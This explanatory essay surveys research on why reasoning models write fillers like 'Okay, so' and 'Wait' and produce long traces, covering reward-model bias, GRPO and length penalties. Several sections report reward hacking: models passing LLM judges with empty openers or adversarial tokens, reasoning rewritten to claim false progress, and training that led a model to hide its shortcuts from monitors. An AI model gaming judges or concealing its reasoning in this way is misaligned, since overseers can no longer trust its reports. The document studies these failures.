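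But gpt-oss does use hesitation words. "Wait" and "Actually" are among the words in its traces that were hardest for a student model to predict, and the same kind of list for R1 includes "Perhaps" and "probably". These lists don't show how often each model writes the words. The comparisons with gpt-oss also cover length and branching, not openers, and none of them includes Moonshot's Kimi models. So it is hard to say how typical R1's "Okay, so" is of models that didn't learn from it or from similar data.

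Even less is known about closed models. As Shmidman and colleagues note, Google's Gemini 2.5 doesn't show users its reasoning traces, and neither does o1. Their visible answers don't help much either. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* found that these answers look more like the output of models without reasoning training than like open reasoning traces. If a company shows a summary of the reasoning, the summary may leave out hesitation words or add new ones.

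DeepSeek chose a conversational style mainly because users like reading it. That reason matters much less for closed models, whose traces users never see, though their developers may still have trained them on conversational examples.

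## Does preference tuning reward a slow start?

Preference tuning mostly doesn't reward a slow start. DeepSeek built its users' taste for conversational traces into the example data, whereas preference tuning directly rewards what people like. For some years such rewards did make visible answers longer. But current reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that sound unsure, and the reward model that scored R1's helpfulness didn't process the trace. Preference tuning is therefore a poor explanation for "Hmm", though it may help explain why a visible answer begins with "Sure!".

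### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the score. To train it, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one a person, or another model, preferred. They then need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that A wins is

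P(A wins) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that a response wins depends only on the difference between the two scores. With equal scores, each response wins half the time. With a difference of 1, the higher-scoring response wins 73% of the time, and with a difference of 2, it wins 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

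Suppose that people comparing two equally good answers pick the longer one 62% of the time. The reward model can match this by adding 0.5 to the longer answer's score, because 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) is about 0.62. Raters may not even notice this mild preference. But in the next stage, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The language model can get the extra 0.5 on every prompt by writing more, which is easier than writing something better, so its answers get longer. Developers usually limit this drift with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

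An opener gets very little of this bonus. If 100 extra tokens add 0.5 to the score and the bonus grows in proportion to length, a five-token opener adds 0.025, enough to win 50.6% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. Any other five tokens would have the same effect. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found instead that scores rose steeply with length for short answers and levelled off for long ones. Five more tokens at the start of a trace with thousands of tokens would therefore add almost nothing, even if the reward model were given the trace.

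### How much of preference tuning was length?

In the early days of preference tuning, a great deal of it was. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama model in three settings: WebGPT, a set of general questions with human comparisons, Stack, technical questions where upvotes decided the winner, and RLCD, conversations with automatically generated comparisons. They then repeated the tuning without a reward model, using a formula that only counts tokens:

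reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before tuning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after tuning with the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, tuned with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, tuned with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |

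The third row comes from sorting answers into bands of similar length and measuring how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so nearly all of the gain came from answers moving into bands of greater length.

The last two rows suggest that the learned reward worked little better than simply counting tokens. But OpenAI models chose the winners in place of people, and those models may themselves favour long answers. Tuning with the length formula also did more than add words. On WebGPT it produced answers averaging only 118 tokens, which won nearly as often as the 230-token answers from normal tuning. Singhal and colleagues also tried taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model. Those answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. The researchers suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model ruled out repetitive padding,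 so the model had to lengthen its answers with more descriptive text.

The longer answer was preferred slightly more often in all three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, and in 58% of pairs in the test set that Zhao, Cai and colleagues used. But when Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length, their reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The model seems to have learned little about those answers apart from their length.

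Longer answers often contain more information, so a preference for them isn't always a mistake. To separate the effect of length from that of information, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 compare its own normal answers with altered ones. More detailed answers won more often than normal ones. But answers repeated three times won less than half the time, and so did wordy answers full of broad, unrelated details. Restating the question or writing "let me think about this" adds no information either, so a judge like GPT-4 is least likely to favour this kind of extra length.

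Length bias persists in preference comparisons. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer than the losing ones, even where they were no safer.

### Newer reward models mark down hesitation

Some reward models now have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four recent and one older, on grade-school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a right answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a wordier version of the right answer (about 480 words). A reward model without length bias would prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the right answer was short or wordy.

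The older, DeBERTa-based model did no better than chance with answers of normal length but often chose the right answer when it was wordy. Several of the newer models did worse when the right answer was wordy, sometimes ranking a concise wrong answer above it. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

All five models marked down hedging. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is", followed by the answer, with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the same answer. Ideally, a reward model that can solve the problem would rank the four possibilities like this, from best to worst:

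1. right and direct
2. right but hedged
3. wrong but hedged
4. wrong and direct

All five models usually scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

A model tuned with such a reward should learn to sound confident in its visible answer. If this affects the trace at all, it should remove "Hmm" and "I'm not super confident". The contrast between R1's doubtful traces and its confident answers fits this, but DeepSeek's instructions for writing the example answers would produce the same contrast.

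The evidence is indirect, because a hedge about the final answer differs from a "Wait" in the middle of a calculation, where the doubt may be gone by the end. Most of the test questions also had checkable answers. Fein and colleagues measured only what the reward models score highly, and didn't train a language model on these rewards to see what it would learn.

The penalty on hedging was easy to weaken. Fein and colleagues averaged the reward model's internal activity over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference as a "hedging" direction. They then removed the activity along that direction before the model computed its score. Afterwards, each reward model tended to score direct answers higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where it had ranked them wrongly. Average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. The reward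 models apparently contained some information about when doubt was justified, but a general penalty on hedging had masked it.

### Do reward models favour "Sure, here are"?

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best direct evidence on preambles. One pattern in the study, called "affirmative", is an answer that begins with agreement, such as "Sure, here are five countries that start with the letter 'S'". The researchers removed only this opening from 200 answers and had seven models choose between the original and edited versions. An unbiased model would choose each version half the time.

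| Model making the choice | How often the version with the preamble won |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | 85% |
| FsfairX | 59.5% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 47.75% |
| OffsetBias | 30.5% |
| ArmoRM | 28.5% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 21% |

Whether a preamble raises the score therefore depends on which model does the scoring. A developer who used GPT-4 Turbo to label comparisons may well have taught a model to begin with "Sure!", while one who used ArmoRM would probably have discouraged it. All the scoring models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't show how current reward models score preambles.

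Human preference for the preamble looks weak. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of a public chatbot site, the preamble appeared in 7.3% of the preferred answers and 6.5% of the others. The preferred answers were also longer and had more exclamation marks, so even this small difference may not reflect a preference for the preamble.

A small bias in the preference data can have a large effect. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons with no lists in any answer, and it chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added comparisons in which the version with a list always won. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model chose the list 77.5% of the time. They tested lists and bold text, not openings such as "Sure", but a preamble is an equally simple pattern to learn.

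A preamble may also benefit from coming first. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, lists "prefix bias" among the known problems of preference data, meaning that the early part of an answer has too much influence on people's judgments. This bias doesn't favour a slow start in particular, because a direct first sentence would benefit just as much.

### Which text does each reward read?

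A reward can directly favour "Hmm" only if it scores the text containing that word. *DeepSeek-R1* specifies which text each reward scored in DeepSeek's last round of reinforcement learning.

| Reward | Text it depends on | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Final answer or program | A fixed rule or set of tests finds it correct |
| Format | Markers around the trace | The response has the required structure |
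| Language | Trace | More of the words are in the target language |
| Helpfulness | Visible answer only | A reward model scores it higher |
| Harmlessness | Trace and visible answer | A reward model judges it safe |

DeepSeek left the trace out of the helpfulness reward to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. It trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers to questions that don't need reasoning. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair four times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected answers comparable across the whole dataset. The reward was therefore unlikely to favour long answers, and it couldn't directly reward a slow start in the trace.

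The harmlessness reward covered the trace, but DeepSeek trained it on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, not on comparisons of style. A cautious-sounding trace might have scored as slightly safer, but no published DeepSeek result suggests that this happened. The language reward counts "Okay" in an English trace the same as any other English word.

DeepSeek also added preference rewards late, using them only in the final 400 of that last round's 1,700 training steps, because it found that longer use could lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward model. By then R1 had learned to write "Okay, so" from its example traces. R1-Zero learned to write "Wait" without any preference rewards.

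### How a reward can change text it doesn't read

Leaving the trace out of the reward doesn't fully protect it from change. DeepSeek's algorithm compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely, including their traces. Suppose the model writes 16 poems, and the highest-scoring ones happen to follow traces that begin with "Okay". Training then makes "Okay" more likely, even though the reward model scored only the poems.

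If the opener has no influence on the poems, other openers will come out ahead on other prompts, and the effects should roughly cancel out over many prompts. If "Okay" does lead to better poems, the effects will add up, and preference tuning would then strengthen the opener because of what it leads the model to write, not because anyone likes the word.

Style can also spread from the answer to the trace, since the same network writes both. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in which penalizing the visible answer also changed the trace, an effect it calls "feedback spillover". Penalizing hedging in visible answers might likewise reduce hesitation in traces, but researchers haven't measured this for words like "Hmm".

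A reward computed directly from the trace can have a much larger effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally took the model's written reasoning as input. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

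Similarly, if a reward penalized "Wait" in the trace, the model might stop writing the word without changing how often it checks its work. In the experiments that banned the word, models expressed the same doubt in other ways.

### When a judge gives credit for an opener alone

In one case, training with a reward for correct answers has rewarded openers directly. When answers vary too much for a fixed rule to check, some developers use another language model as a judge. The judge gets the question, a reference answer and the response, and outputs YES or NO.

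Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a flaw in this method when one of their training runs collapsed. The model stopped solving problems, and its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, with only phrases such as "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking these as correct.

They then gave a range of judges such phrases as complete responses. The table shows how often four general-purpose models accepted them as correct answers to grade-school maths problems.

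| Judge | A single space | ":" | "Thought process:" | "Let's solve this problem step by step." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.0% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 24.4% | 21.1% | 53.6% |
| o1 | 17.2% | 16.9% | 34.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 14.8% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 6.4% |

In many cases the judges accepted a blank space nearly as often as words that suggest careful thought, or more often, so they weren't responding to the appearance of thought. But the words sometimes mattered. On problems from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a blank space 17.9% of the time and "Thought process:" 82.3% of the time.

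This is an example of training that rewards an opener, but the result looks nothing like R1's traces. Once the opener alone was enough to earn the reward, the model dropped the reasoning that should have followed. DeepSeek avoided this risk in R1's reasoning problems by checking answers with fixed rules and tests, such as looking for the correct number in a box, which "Thought process:" alone would fail.

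Some obvious remedies made the problem worse. The larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted empty phrases 66.8% of the time overall, compared with 12.6% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues had the 7B model reason before each verdict and take a majority vote over five attempts, its error rate on grade-school maths rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt cut the 72B model's error rate on the same maths problems from 87.6% to zero, but on a general reasoning set only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

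The most effective fix was to train the judge on examples of the problem. Zhao, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it NO. A typical one was "To solve the problem, we need to find" followed by a description of the task. They fine-tuned two judges on these and 160,000 normal examples, after which the judges accepted almost none of the empty phrases. The smaller judge's verdicts still closely matched human judgments of ordinary answers. This training teaches the judge that an opener isn't a solution by itself, but it doesn't penalise an opener that comes before a full solution.

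Later judges remain easy to mislead. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) searched automatically for short token sequences that make a judge output "yes". In 22 of 24 tests across six judges, the judge accepted these sequences more than 90% of the time when they replaced the whole response. Retraining one judge with Zhao, Liu and colleagues' method lowered this rate to 15.0%, and training on the wider set of sequences lowered it to 10.0%. The attack was much weaker when the sequence was added to a full but wrong solution, with success rates of at most 23% for judges built on Qwen and Gemma models.

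In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, the phrases replaced the whole answer. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) instead tested judges that read an agent's reasoning to decide whether it had completed a task. Rewriting the reasoning to claim progress that hadn't happened misled the judges most. Changes in style misled them less, and making the reasoning sound reflective had comparatively little effect. So even a judge that reads the whole trace may give little extra credit for filler such as "Hmm".

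## Does training on correct answers make reasoning longer than it needs to be?

Training on correct answers often makes reasoning longer than it needs to be. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers usually has no penalty for length, and a common version of the algorithm penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones. When researchers add a length penalty, reasoning traces can shrink by a third to a half or more with no loss of average accuracy, though accuracy on the hardest problems may fall. Some of the growth in length is probably useful, because length and accuracy still rise together after researchers correct the algorithm's bias toward long wrong answers.

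### How R1-Zero's responses grew

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps without example traces, and its responses grew steadily longer. Three people chose ten "reflective" words to track, including "wait", "mistake", "check" and "but". The model's use of them rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

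At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and accuracy and length both jumped. A response cut off before its final answer gets no reward for correctness, so the old limit had discouraged very long attempts. Raising it was an external modification, although DeepSeek describes the growth in length as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". Use of "wait" spiked at about the same time, and it is hard to tell how much of that spike was a newly learned habit and how much came from the extra room.

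The count of reflective words is also hard to interpret, because the responses got longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 competition problems and found that the average length of correct answers had grown about eightfold, from 621 characters to 4,965. If DeepSeek counted words per response, a five- to sevenfold rise in reflective words would mean that they made up no more of the text than before. The rise of "wait" from almost nothing is better evidence of a change in style.

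### How GRPO gives credit to tokens

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, it works like this:

1. The model writes a group of responses, 16 in R1-Zero's case.
2. A checker gives each response a reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software calculates each response's *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group: A = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.
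4. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, within limits on how far the model can move at once.

If 4 of the 16 responses are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every token in a right response then gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

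This method gives every token in a response the same advantage, whether or not the token was useful. In a right response, "Hmm" gets the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem. Training can separate useful tokens from useless ones only over many responses, because a useless word should appear in wrong answers as often as in right ones. If all 16 responses begin with "Okay", the four positive advantages and the twelve negative ones cancel exactly, so training doesn't make the opener more or less likely.

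Luck also matters in a group of 16. If a useless "Hmm" appears in three right responses and five wrong ones, those eight responses' advantages add up to about +2.3, so training makes "Hmm" more likely. As with preference rewards, such accidents should average out over many questions. But the reward doesn't specifically discourage a harmless habit, so it can persist indefinitely. This is a plausible way for filler to arise as a by-product of training.

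*DeepSeekMath* also tested a more precise method, in which a second model scores each step of the reasoning and a token's credit depends only on the scores of steps that finish after it. This worked better than giving the whole response one score. DeepSeek didn't use it for R1-Zero because the model being trained can learn to exploit the scoring model.

### Why long failures get off lightly

*DeepSeekMath* contains another detail that affects length. Leaving out the limits on movement, training maximises

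(1/G) × Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) × Σₜ (ratioᵢₜ × Aᵢ)

where G is the number of responses, |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and the ratio is how likely the updated model is to write token t compared with the old one. Because of the division by |oᵢ|, each token's weight is the advantage divided by the length of the response. With advantages of +1 and −1, for simplicity, the weights are:

| | 100-token response | 1,000-token response |
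|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.01 per token | +0.001 per token |
| Wrong | −0.01 per token | −0.001 per token |

As Liu, Chen and colleagues point out, training discourages each token of the long wrong answer only a tenth as much as each token of the short one. The model's wrong answers therefore tend to get longer, while its right answers tend to get shorter.

The division also stops the positive and negative weights on a shared opener from canceling out. If a right response of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 1,000 both begin with "Okay", the opener gets a net weight of +0.01 − 0.001 = +0.009. If the lengths are swapped, it gets −0.009. Training could therefore strengthen or weaken "Okay" whether or not it helps, though the effect may be too small to matter.

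It isn't clear whether R1-Zero's training had this bias, so the bias may not explain its long responses. *DeepSeek-R1* and the earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* both give the formula without the division by length, which means every token counts fully, however long the response is. DeepSeek may have simplified the formula for print, or it may have changed the algorithm, since the R1 paper credits two researchers with refining GRPO after its first version.

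DeepSeek's choice of algorithm, GRPO, may also have encouraged length. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm, usually subtracts a small amount from the reward at every token for moving away from a reference model. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that PPO may limit length because these deductions add up over a long response. GRPO keeps this penalty separate from the reward.

### What happens without the bias

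Liu, Chen and colleagues propose a corrected version called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right", which removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. If one response out of 16 is right, for example, the standard deviation is 0.24, about half of the 0.5 when eight are right, so the same difference in reward counts about twice as much.

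They trained a small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition maths problems with each version. At first, responses grew longer as the reward rose with both. When the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On five sets of test problems, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate. The researchers saw the same difference in length with a small Llama model that they had first trained on more mathematical text.

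This is good evidence that the bias caused the part of the growth that brought no improvement. The bias can't be the only cause of growth, because responses also grew under Dr. GRPO. DAPO-32B is also evidence of other causes, because it writes nearly seven times as much on the AIME as its base model even though its training algorithm averages over all the tokens in a group instead of within each response.

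R1-Zero's right answers are further evidence that something other than the bias makes responses longer. The bias should make right answers shorter, but they became eight times as long. This isn't conclusive, because R1-Zero also solved harder problems than its base model did. The model also has to write an attempt before a checker can mark it wrong, so a habit of writing at length learned from failures could easily carry over to successes.

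Other researchers doubt that the bias matters much. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong responses have roughly balanced effects in GRPO. In GSPO, a related algorithm, right responses dominate and the same bias makes outputs shorter. *R²PO* (2026) measured a small effect on 100 grade-school problems, where continued GRPO training lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens and left right ones at 212. That is too few problems to show much about traces of thousands of tokens. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right and wrong responses separately and found the same pattern in accuracy after removing the bias. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found that the correction mainly changes length.

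The bias was common in open-source software. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five widely used implementations of PPO, and all five divided by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code, where it does no harm because every stretch of text has the same length. Early attempts to reproduce R1-Zero's growing responses may therefore have reproduced the bias too. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most training libraries now average over all tokens in a group, so the bias is a weaker explanation for newer models.

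### Base models already wrote "wait"

Models can write reflectively before any reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues found self-reflection in nearly all the base models they tested, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. One DeepSeek-V3-Base response includes "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

The researchers counted such cases by combining a list of phrases like "double-check" with the judgment of GPT-4o-mini. They left "wait" off the list because it produced too many false positives. Qwen models tended to write "check again" and Llama models "think again", which the researchers attribute to different pretraining data. DeepSeek reports that some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so its base model may have picked up some of its style from those answers.

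GRPO can strengthen only what the model already sometimes writes, which included these occasional reflections. R1-Zero reflects more often than its base model. Liu, Chen and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared those with and without reflection. In nearly half of the cases, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. Reflection may still have helped, because a model may reflect more when an attempt has already gone wrong.

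### When does GRPO lengthen responses?

*Cliff* (2026) derives a condition for whether GRPO makes responses longer or shorter when every token carries the full advantage, apparently without the division by length. Suppose a right response has 2,000 tokens and an advantage of +1, and a wrong one has 1,000 tokens and an advantage of −1. The advantages over all tokens sum to 2,000 − 1,000 = +1,000, so training encourages more tokens than it discourages and responses get longer. If the wrong response were longer, the sum would be negative and responses would get shorter. On this account, GRPO amplifies whatever relationship between length and correctness already exists in the model's responses.

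This fits R1-Zero if its short attempts at hard problems usually failed. It would also explain why responses sometimes shrink. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO to answer questions about audio ended up writing almost nothing before its answer. Training on correct answers therefore doesn't always produce long traces. Their length probably depends on whether writing more helps with the task.

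In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) attribute the growth in response length to the combination of giving every token equal credit and dividing by response length. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining three or four numbers to reach a target, and compared GRPO with repeated fine-tuning on the model's own responses.

Fine-tuning only on right responses left length about constant. When the model was also trained away from wrong responses, its wrong answers first became shorter and then grew substantially, as they did under GRPO. Its right answers grew only slightly.

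The comparison suggests that learning from failures accounts for much of the growth, at least on this puzzle. It doesn't separate the two suspected causes, because no version kept equal credit while removing the division by length. Dr. GRPO keeps equal credit and removes the division, and its wrong answers stay much shorter, so the division seems to matter more than equal credit.

Samineni and colleagues also argue that GRPO is essentially fine-tuning on a model's own filtered responses, and that longer traces are therefore a poor sign of better reasoning. But training on only the correct responses lowered accuracy on Countdown from GRPO's 71.4% to 53.6%.

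*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) similarly found that GRPO was better than fine-tuning on correct responses alone, mainly on hard problems. GRPO's traces were longer, and between 1.3% and 10.3% of them hit the 4,352-token limit and were counted as wrong, compared with at most 3.3% after fine-tuning. Even if every fine-tuned response that hit the limit had been correct, GRPO would still have been six to eight points ahead. The longer traces therefore came with a real gain in accuracy, but this doesn't show that every extra token contributed to it.

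### Making the model pay for length

DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 still reasons excessively about some simple questions. An obvious remedy is to make tokens cost something during training. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compare several ways to do this, including two penalties:

- **Relative length:** a right answer earns 1 − α × f, where f rises from 0 to 1 as the answer gets longer compared with the model's other right answers to the same question. The number α sets the strength of the penalty. Wrong answers earn nothing.
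- **Length and difficulty:** every answer loses β × length × the share of attempts at that question that are right. A token therefore costs nine times as much on a problem that the model solves 90% of the time as on one it solves 10% of the time.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, penalised both length and the number of words like "wait" and "hmm". They used five sets of maths problems to test two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 53.1% less and gained 5.8 points of accuracy on average. The model with 7 billion wrote 35.0% less and gained 2.7 points.

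Penalising the words doesn't seem necessary for shorter traces. An earlier method called TLMRE, which penalises only length, shortened the smaller model's responses by 58.1% and raised average accuracy by 1.4 points. Skipping the trace altogether saved 81% of the tokens but cost 12.8 points. The average for TLMRE conceals a difference between easy and hard problems:

| Smaller model, before and after TLMRE | Accuracy | Tokens |
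|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.5% → 84.3% | 1,009 → 530 |
| MATH-500 | 80.2% → 82.1% | 4,582 → 1,800 |
| AIME 2024 | 30.0% → 25.8% | 12,256 → 5,386 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.4% → 19.6% | 12,201 → 4,581 |

On GSM8K, the model did better with about half the tokens. On both AIMEs it lost a few points, so some of the tokens it cut may have been useful there. Shorter traces may not have caused the gains, because the original model had learned only by imitation, and reinforcement learning on correct answers might have improved it even without a length penalty.

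Nohara and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every model the same reinforcement learning and varying only how they control length. Accuracy usually rose with length up to some point, then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME with about 6,600 tokens per response, but 19.5% with over 12,000 when trained without a length penalty. Qwen3-1.7B, however, did at least as well without a penalty. The models without a penalty were trained with an average over all tokens in the group, so the division by response length can't explain their extra tokens.

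When Nohara and colleagues sampled many responses to each problem, the most common answer was right more often with longer responses, even where average accuracy had stopped improving. In an invented example, a model with short traces solves one problem in nine of ten attempts and another in two, giving the same wrong answer in the other eight. A model with long traces solves each problem in five of ten attempts, and its wrong answers vary. The first model has higher average accuracy (55% against 50%), but its most common answer is right on only one problem, while the second model's is right on both. Extra tokens can therefore be useful to someone who takes the most common answer from many responses, even if they would be wasteful for someone who reads only one.

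Length penalties can also be badly designed. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) shows that if wrong answers earn zero, they distort the baseline that GRPO uses to judge length. When a model solves a question half the time, GRPO in effect compares each right answer with half the average length of the right answers, so an answer of average length looks twice as long as it should be. *Know When to Stop* (2026) argues against counting tokens at all, because this also penalises long reasoning that a complex problem needs. Its method gives separate credit to segments of a trace and looks for places where the answer drifts.

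The same pressure toward longer answers exists when the reward comes from a reward model. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), preference tuning with ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat test, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Rescaling the reward to account for length kept the average at 1,178 while the model's score rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

Developers can also train one model to reason at several lengths, so that users can choose an effort setting. L1, a research method, trains a model with explicit length targets. Developers could also vary the penalty with the setting in the prompt, penalizing each token more at low effort than at high effort. Nohara and colleagues' models, each trained with a different penalty, give an idea of the range of lengths this could produce.

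### How many of the tokens were necessary?

For problems like those in MATH-500, the small distilled model evidently didn't need more than 40% of the tokens it previously wrote. The true figure could be lower, since better training might shorten the traces further. For AIME problems, the number of tokens it needs depends on how much accuracy someone is willing to lose.

Training that never involves very long traces can also work well. Liu, Chen and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that was already good at maths. With a limit of 3,000 tokens, it solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME (43.3%). DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 10.0% under that limit and 33.3% with 8,000 tokens. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the DeepSeek model reached 52.5% with about 12,000 tokens per response. Most of the problems that models of this size can solve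 therefore don't seem to require a very long trace, but a long one may help with a few more.

Some tokens may be useful only during training. In the preference-tuning experiment with Qwen3-8B, responses under the rescaled reward grew longer and then shorter, while performance held steady. A model may have to write at length to find a method that works, and only later learn to apply it in fewer tokens.

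Penalties on total length barely penalize an opener directly. With the relative penalty at α = 0.2, if the lengths of correct answers to a question typically differ from their average by about 2,000 tokens, twenty tokens of text like "Okay, so I need to find" lower a reward of 1 by at most 0.0005. But if starting with "Okay" makes an otherwise average trace 2,000 tokens longer, the reward falls by about 0.046, roughly 90 times as much. A length penalty would therefore discourage "Okay" mainly because of the text that follows it.
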